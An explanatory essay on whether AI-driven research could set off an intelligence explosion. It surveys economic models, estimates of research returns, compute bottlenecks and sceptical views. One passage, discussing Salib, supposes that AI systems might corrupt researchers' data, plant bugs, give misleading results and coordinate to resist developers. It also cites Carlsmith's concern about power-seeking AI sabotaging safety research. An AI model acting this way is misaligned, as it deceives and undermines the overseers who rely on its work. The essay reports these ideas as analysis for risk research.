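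Suppose developers reward an AI system for producing paper clips, and in training it comes to value bending metal. It then trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the reward, but the original system now has a stronger rival for the world's metal. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned the wrong goal in this way. Researchers rewarded it for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in a setting with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

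Whether such a system would hold back depends on its ability to improve itself, recognise the risk from a misaligned successor, and align that successor with its own goals. Salib examines every order in which the system could gain these three capabilities.

| First | Second | Third | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Recognising risk | Alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
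| Self-improvement | Alignment | Recognising risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognising risk | Self-improvement | Alignment | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognising risk | Alignment | Self-improvement | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment | Recognising risk | Self-improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment | Self-improvement | Recognising risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

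Salib considers the third row by far the most likely because he assumes that AI generally masters easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because aligned systems are a small fraction of the capable systems one could build. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, very few can advance AI research, and no one has solved alignment. He found the same pattern in GPT-4, which could explain the risk but was not very good at AI research.

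He therefore predicts that progress will level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before AI did.

The prediction is weakest for systems that do not recognise the danger. In a footnote, Salib sets aside tool-like AI that has no picture of its own goals but that people might use to improve other AI. He calls this a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement. This excludes a lot, since a system can find bugs, tune a training run or test a thousand small changes without any view of its own future. A system may also be able to recite the risk argument, having read it many times, without acting on it. Salib expects the pause to come at about human level, but a system that improved itself for two years before it recognised the danger could be far beyond that.

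An AI system that has solved alignment for itself would have no reason to pause. Salib replies that if alignment were easy enough for this to be likely, people would probably solve it soon too. But the problem may be easier for the AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, and that AI systems may be better than people at interpreting AI minds because they might "think" in the same language. The essay presents this as grounds for hope, since trustworthy systems could build trustworthy successors, but a system with bad goals could use the same method to preserve them. It could also begin with changes that put its goals at little risk, such as faster hardware. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe for the AI, but he thinks building it would take so much physical activity that people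 might notice.

The largest difficulty is that companies already direct AI to do this research. A model only has to do the work assigned to it, whether or not it wants a successor. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the plateau by pushing AI past human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together. To prevent that, the AI systems would have to refuse or resist. He suggests they might corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs or produce misleading results, and might coordinate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code. But developers look for such behaviour and train against it. An AI system that expected its developers to replace it anyway would also have less to lose by taking the risk of building its own successor.

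Carlsmith fears the opposite kind of sabotage, in which power-seeking AI systems undermine safety research while leaving capabilities research alone. Which kind is more likely depends on whether a system expects more capable AI to serve its goals or threaten them. The incentives Salib describes could make some systems reluctant to help build more capable AI, but they give people an interval only if the systems can act on that reluctance against their developers' wishes, or if the developers agree to wait.

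## The case that the threshold depends on the whole research process

Economists who model AI research mostly deny that any level of AI ability marks the threshold, though people who expect a quick crossing and people who expect a usable interval both tend to assume that one does. In the economists' models, a gain in ability starts a self-sustaining acceleration only if it adds more to research than the next improvement requires, and that requirement depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. How much the gain adds depends on the computing power available to run the system and on how much of its work reaches the next model. The same AI could therefore cross the threshold at one company and not at another.

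### Deriving the condition

Chan and colleagues derive the usual condition from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a fixed set of computers can do with it, and dA/dt is how fast *A* is rising. *E* is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for skill and speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.8, doubling them makes progress only about 1.74 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they would add the same amount every year, so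 the percentage improvement would shrink as the total grows.

Full automation ties *E* to *A*. Suppose better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs. The same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles whenever *A* does. If the software instead makes each AI researcher more capable, the step needs a further assumption, that such gains are worth a proportional increase in numbers. Chan and colleagues call this potentially questionable. On either route *E* equals *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant, and the equation becomes

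dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where *c* is k^λ. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional rate of growth:

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if this rate rises with *A*, which happens when λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Two research fields that AI has fully automated can fall on opposite sides of the threshold even if their AI researchers are equally good and equally numerous. If λ is 0.8 in both fields, but β is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, then *r* is 0.8 in the first and 1.6 in the second. Once the software in each field has doubled ten times, each has 1,024 times as many AI researchers as it started with. In the first field, where ideas get harder faster, the growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, because 1,024^(−0.2) is 1/4. In the second, it has risen eightfold,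 because 1,024^0.3 is 8.

Ability still matters, because *E* rises in step with *A* only once AI can do all the research. Someone who puts the threshold near human level can accept the derivation and also hold that *r* is above 1, in which case full automation would be the threshold. But Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, so even a real acceleration would end.

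### What the estimates show

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought, defines *r* as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement in software.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research effort in three subfields of AI. They measured effort by the number of published papers and output by estimated improvements in software efficiency. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models the central value is 1.89, with a 90 percent credible interval (the range that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value) from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision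 it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. A value of 0.38 means that doubling the research effort makes the software 30 percent better, while a value of 2.71 means that it makes the software more than six times as good.

The average central value of λ across the three subfields is 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas if researchers duplicated each other's work, progress would be less than twice as fast. The data probably can't separate the two exponents well. Forethought's estimates of *r* for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These are less relevant to advanced AI, but they suggest that *r* varies considerably between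 fields.

Growing computing power may have pushed the estimates up. AI companies' computing power grew rapidly while their software improved, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a much larger advantage when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little. Attributing the whole gain to research therefore makes an estimate too high for a period when computing power stays constant.

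Other flaws could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out gains from further training after the main run and from better tools around the model. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from outside it. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that research effort probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so adding universities to an estimate based on company data would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise *r*. Extra ability may also be worth more than the proportional increase in numbers that the derivation assumes.

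Even an accurate figure for the past might not hold after full automation. The equation was built for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply that effort many times within a few years. The equation also leaves out experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat as a separate input in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Ho and Whitfill reckon that if experiment compute stayed fixed, all their estimates could fall below 1.

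### Acceleration with people still doing some of the work

The derivation of *r* starts from full automation, but AI is already speeding up research that people still largely direct. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper first released in July, give a condition that also covers partial automation. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates when

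direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

The direct effect is how better algorithms change the pace of further improvement without help from AI. It is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. The product in brackets is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster.

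Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, and a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8 percent more capable. If a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent, the total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9, and growth slows down. If AI then takes on more of the work, so that the same gain speeds up research by 0.7 percent, the total rises to 1.06, and the company has crossed the threshold while people still do part of the research. Under full automation, the total becomes 1 − β + λ, and the condition is again that *r* is above 1.

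Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with recent data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. On their figures, AI crosses the threshold if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by at least 15 percent.

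The actual gain seems to have been smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, while engineers at Anthropic later reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

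This margin may be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure instead of a tripling lowers the requirement to about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent would exceed. The 9 percent gain is also an average over 16 points, so the current rate could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, for example, the current rate would be 19 percent a point. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the requirement is higher than 15 percent.

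A company could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half, and the other process limits any further gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where it can easily check results, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. An acceleration might also stay within easily checked work such as software and mathematics, with much slower progress elsewhere.

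In a note for the evaluation group METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why more capable AI may not be enough

Most models of the feedback loop treat AI progress as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this lets quantity substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Unlike in everyday usage, doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

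Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 9,000 more. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to this company and to one whose AI is ten times as efficient. It assumes that extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little on another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and that each company divides people and AI between tasks as well as it can.

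| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Total research capacity, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 9,000 | 3,600 |
| 90 percent | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 90,000 | 3,960 |
| 99 percent | 90,000 | 91,000 |

When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, everyone is fully employed and the company has the capacity of 10,000 researchers. Raising the share to 99 percent adds no capacity, because the same computing power then has to cover more tasks. Capability gains let the company use its AI workforce more fully but do not enlarge it. Once that benefit runs out, a workforce of fixed size faces ever harder problems and progress slows. Efficiency gains enlarge the workforce, much as population growth would, but they also fail on their own, because people can't keep up with the tasks AI can't do. With AI limited to half the tasks, ten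 times as much AI labour raises capacity only from 3,600 researchers to 3,960.

In this model, an explosion therefore happens only if both improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. It doesn't require full automation, since AI never does quite every task, but the share left to people has to shrink quickly.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must be above 1. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold, which gives a return on efficiency of 1.07. For capability he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. That makes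 the return on capability 3.45.

Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws, and its rate of progress affected the outcome most. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

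The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck depends heavily on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. Choosing which idea to pursue might take an experienced researcher an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can write code for a week. If much of the remaining human work is like that, AI is taking it over more slowly than longer time horizons suggest. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

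### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an infection will spread:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that remains after review, testing, training and deployment. σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as AI advances. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

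If *a* is 3, σ is 2 and half the potential gain survives, the number is 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and using AI-written code, so that 80 percent survives, the number rises to 1.2 and the company crosses the threshold with the same AI model. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the number, because the company finds improvements faster but also uses up the easy ones faster.

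Delay is the time an improvement in AI takes to make research more productive. It doesn't affect whether the number is above 1, but it limits how fast gains can grow. If the number is 1.1 and the delay is six months, an extra gain can grow by at most 10 percent every six months, however much effort the company puts in, so it would take more than three and a half years to double.

A crossing may not show in capability curves at first, because when the reproduction number is just above 1, the extra growth is too slow to tell apart from ordinary progress. The curves can also suggest a crossing that hasn't happened, since a company that spends heavily on staff and computers can improve its models very quickly with a reproduction number well below 1. Burtsev argues that detecting a crossing would require measuring the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of research over several development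 cycles.

A group of companies can cross the threshold together even if none would alone, because they learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other in the next cycle. On its own, either company's gains would shrink each cycle. But if both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle, 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, and the gains keep growing. A regulator who measured each company separately would miss this growth.

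Acceleration can also be temporary. Burtsev assumes that a given approach to AI has a ceiling and that research gets harder without limit as AI nears it, so the reproduction number eventually falls back below 1. A major new idea could raise the ceiling and start another acceleration. In one scenario, the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches broadly human ability. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. Burtsev chose the values for these scenarios to illustrate different patterns, and nobody has yet measured *a*, χ or σ directly.

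### Self-reference as the threshold

A proposal from July 2026 ties the threshold to the AI system itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and modify itself accordingly. They compare this with von Neumann's automaton, which needs a description of itself to build its equal.

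Their argument starts from programs that print their own source code. Such a program contains a template of itself and an instruction to fill in the template with the template's own text, so it can copy itself completely without any outside input. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, generalises this. For any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation is to simulate a program for a limited time, evaluate it and modify its code, then some program does this to itself and can output a successor that does the same.

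The theorem proves that such programs exist. It does not prove that they get better, or rule out self-improvement in systems built differently. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement requires introspection. They note that language models revising their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds, and can get worse without outside feedback. They think current models have only partial introspection, and see no evidence that these models can fully inspect and modify themselves.

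None of the economic models requires this ability. An AI system can find a better training method and test it on a new model without understanding how it works itself, much as people improved language models for years without understanding the numbers inside them. These tests also provide outside feedback that a model doesn't get from rereading its own answers.

The conjecture is easier to reconcile with the economic models if it applies to a company's whole research system. An AI company's code, data and training instructions form a fairly complete description of how to build its models, and AI agents can read and edit much of it. The company may therefore already have most of the self-description that Zhang and colleagues require, but it could still fall short of the threshold if each improvement does too little to help produce the next.

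## The case that self-improvement fades

Most people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming accept that AI already helps build better AI, but they deny that this help can grow fast enough to sustain itself. In their view, AI keeps improving because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people. Without that growth, software progress would slow down even if AI did all the research. If they are right, AI will never cross the threshold, and the window will not end suddenly.

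Even if self-improvement fades, the changes could be dramatic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues against a runaway loop but expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress that is closer to linear than exponential, along with socially destabilising changes within a few years. AI could still become too dangerous to work with, though people would have more warning.

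### Growing effort and steady progress

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made an influential early version of this case in a 2017 essay. He argued that what a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing, tools and the problems around it as well as its brain, so improving the brain alone soon runs into limits elsewhere. His example was a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. Chollet also pointed out that no single person has ever designed a mind. He argued that if people manage it, they will do so as a civilisation, using one another's books and tools, and he saw no reason why one machine slightly cleverer than a person should manage it alone.

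He then pointed to science as a self-improving system that already exists. It produces instruments, methods and computers that help scientists make further discoveries, and the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and that mathematics was advancing little faster in 2017 than in 1920. The first discoveries in a field are the easiest, large fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers need longer and longer training. He expected the same obstacles to slow AI research done by AI.

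Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2017 Chollet could describe AI systems as extremely specialised, good at Go or at sorting images and useless at anything else. Since then, single language models have learned to program, translate and do mathematics without a body or a childhood. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, though it can't edit his videos. Mathematics now advances faster than it did in 1920. AI models also learn from much of what civilisation has written, so they start with much of the environment that Chollet considered essential.

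His argument about friction has held up better. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues draw on this work when they write that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research effort.

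These figures do not establish whether *r* is above 1 for AI, because better chips do not add chip researchers the way better software would add AI researchers. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply.

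### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Naam updates the argument with figures from inside AI companies. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By their own figures, the gap is less than a factor of two, with a gain of about 9 percent per index point against the 15 percent required. The conclusion depends heavily on how much each new AI system adds to research.

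Naam (2026) thinks self-improvement adds little, because AI can still do only short pieces of real research reliably. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data from OpenAI and Google with two well-known curves. One extends METR's time horizon to newer models using their scores on the Epoch index. The other comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent around 2027.

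The extended METR curve put the best AI systems at tasks of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, at a success rate of 80 percent. Naam calculates that the horizons for real work were about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes the curve's figure 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, but the gap is still large. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than either curve between June and October.

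His critics reply that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15 percent of them, an AI system would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, so a very capable system could have a very short measured horizon. They also suggest that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Neither reply justifies a forecast that treats benchmark horizons as a measure of everyday research, but a horizon of 12 minutes probably understates what AI contributes.

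Naam's other main argument is that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the one before.

The objection is that this result can depend on how ability is measured. Suppose a company triples its spending every year and its models gain 12 points a year on a capability index. Returns measured in index points diminish steeply, because each point costs three times as much as it did a year earlier. But suppose every 6 points also double the length of the tasks the models can do. Task length then quadruples each year while spending only triples, so returns measured in task length increase. Nobody has shown that an index point or an hour of task length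 is the right unit of ability.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids the problem because it multiplies the effect of better algorithms on AI capability by the effect of capability on research, so the unit of capability cancels out. But applying it requires measuring directly how much research speeds up as AI improves, which is the quantity in dispute. Naam also sees no sign that AI progress as a whole is accelerating, although METR, in a November assessment that Smith quotes, reached the opposite conclusion about Anthropic.

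### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop even if *r* is above 1. Full automation might give a company a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips for testing ideas, and the usual condition for acceleration assumes that the company can put all of that labour to use.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if a company can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements if it can't. Extra researchers could substitute for experiment compute by choosing experiments more carefully or designing smaller ones. If they still had to test every promising idea in a large and costly run, labour and compute would be complements. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

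The table uses a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight. Experiment compute stays fixed, and research output starts at 1.

| Research labour | Output if complements (elasticity 0.5) | Output at the borderline (elasticity 1) | Output if substitutes (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

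If labour and compute are complements, output can't quite double, however many AI researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, partly because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. If the inputs are substitutes, the usual condition applies, and *r* only has to exceed 1. At the borderline between the two cases, with equal weights on labour and compute, *r* has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

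To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee.

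Their first specification counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about 2.6 percent. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and an explosion is possible.

The second specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If those models take ten times as much compute to train, the same number of experiments also takes ten times as much compute. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments, so an explosion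 on fixed hardware is very unlikely.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The first estimate falls to 0.89, just on the complements side, when they calculate compute prices differently. They also note that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

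### Smaller and cheaper experiments

The dispute therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about which methods work at ever larger scales.

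Under Whitfill and Wu's second specification, this reply holds only if AI researchers keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments, so that the same chips can test more and more ideas. A company with as much research compute as it uses to train its largest model can run one experiment at full size or a thousand at a thousandth of the size. If the small experiments are as informative as the full-size one, the benefit is large, but a fixed benefit doesn't change the condition for an explosion.

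Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought study, reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold, so a company in 2019 could have run a 2012 experiment 44 times with the computing power that one run originally took.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes a counterargument. The same software improvement also makes the company's best AI model more powerful. If an experiment is informative only when it matches that AI model, the company can't run more experiments than before. Experiments that use less compute help if a test on last year's kind of AI model still predicts what will work on this year's, so this reply also depends on extrapolation.

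Researchers have tested parts of these replies by measuring large gains in training efficiency and extrapolating successfully from small models. No one has tested whether a vastly larger AI workforce with fixed hardware could keep improving its extrapolations fast enough to avoid the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how far labour can replace compute. Until such results exist, the shortage of experiment compute is a serious reason to doubt an explosion driven by software alone, and probably the best one sceptics have. It is a weaker objection to an acceleration in which companies also keep adding chips.

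Growing training runs may also have inflated the estimates of *r*, because some new methods help most at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient, and this smaller gain is the relevant one for a software-only explosion, because scale would hardly grow. With these numbers, an estimate of 1.2 for *r* would fall to about 0.9.

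Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he thinks companies probably compare their methods every few months, which leaves training runs little time to grow between comparisons. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

### Data and the choice of what to improve

AI companies could run short of internet text as well as compute. Patel replies that AI researchers can do much to overcome this themselves. He and a student at Princeton compared data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in public data came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples. People can do this work with expertise only in machine learning, so AI that automated machine learning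 research could plausibly do it too.

This reply is convincing for code and mathematics, where a computer can check an AI's attempts. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. A shortage of data might therefore limit which subjects AI masters but not stop it from improving at AI research.

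Checking an answer is easier than deciding which questions to pursue. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. When developers train a model on checkable problems, something has to produce the signal of success and change it when it stops leading to better systems. People at AI companies still do much of this work, so Salvaggio counts them and their tests, along with the model, as part of the system that improves.

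He doubts the model could soon take over the whole loop. Many copies of one model share the same training, and if they set tasks for one another, they may converge on the same few ideas. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise.

As evidence, he cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses and recognising when to abandon a failed approach. The experiment covered only two research questions, which is too few to show a lasting limit. The danger of convergence also applies mainly to a closed loop, whereas an AI company trains new models and tests them on problems from outside the model.

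Patel argues that AI research offers many such tests. Researchers can measure how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He cites an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, that most of the work lies in defining measures a model can't game. Patel answers that a real advance in learning methods tends to show up on many measures at once, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to writing and images. Gaming all of them together would be harder, but someone still has to notice when a whole set of measures has become misleading.

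This kind of work may be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow progress. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow, with more waste and repetition, as a company adds agents and compute.

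Research could speed up greatly even if some tasks always required people. Suppose, in Tadepalli's model, that a company has 1,000 human researchers and people must always do a tenth of the tasks. If all the researchers move to those tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the company's research capacity can approach that of 100,000 researchers but never exceed it, however many AI workers it runs. If people have to do only 1 percent of the tasks, the limit is 10 million researchers. These figures leave out experiment compute, which could impose a much lower limit.

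## What evolution says about the distance and the speed

Natural selection is the only process so far that has produced human-level intelligence without a designer. People on several sides of the debate look to evolution because the brains of human ancestors improved over hundreds of millions of years, while estimates of the feedback loop rely on a few years of company data. Those who expect a short window argue that apes became humans quickly by evolutionary standards, through small changes to the brain, so AI might pass just as quickly from well below human ability to well above it.

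### How selection, engineering and training find improvements

Natural selection works on random mutations. Most are useless or harmful, but an animal with a helpful one tends to leave slightly more descendants. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives standard formulas for how slowly helpful mutations spread. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*.

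A mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million animals, and 94 percent of the time it dies out instead. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, B can't begin to spread until A is common, so the waits add up. Selection also can't preserve a useless part for its future value. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, probably because a partly evolved wheel is useless.

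Engineers can plan through stages that are useless on their own, because they can picture a finished wheel and work backwards to its parts. They can also take a part from one design and put it in another. They can copy an improved program to every machine that runs it, without waiting hundreds of generations for it to spread. Yudkowsky infers that any problem natural selection solved should be easier for engineers than it was for selection, although selection had a long head start.

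Training a neural network resembles both natural selection and human design. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each of the network's numerical values would affect that error, and adjusts all the values slightly to reduce it. Natural selection depends on mutations, each tested over an animal's lifetime, while gradient descent can adjust billions of values in one step and take the next step seconds later. Like selection, gradient descent has no foresight, because each step is based only on what reduces the error now. The people who choose the examples, the measure of error and the design of the network provide the foresight.

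### Yudkowsky's inference from hominid brains

The human line split from the chimpanzee line five or six million years ago. Human brains are now around four times as large as chimpanzee brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy, but the basic anatomy has hardly changed. Technology beyond simple tools came late. Farming began roughly ten thousand years ago, in the last 0.2 percent of the time since the split, and writing, science and computers came later.

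One conclusion Yudkowsky draws from this record is that better algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that evolution found them without needing an enormous brain to run them on. Some people argue that each equal step in intelligence takes ten times as much computing power as the last. If that were true, a fourfold increase in brain size would have produced only about 0.6 of a step.

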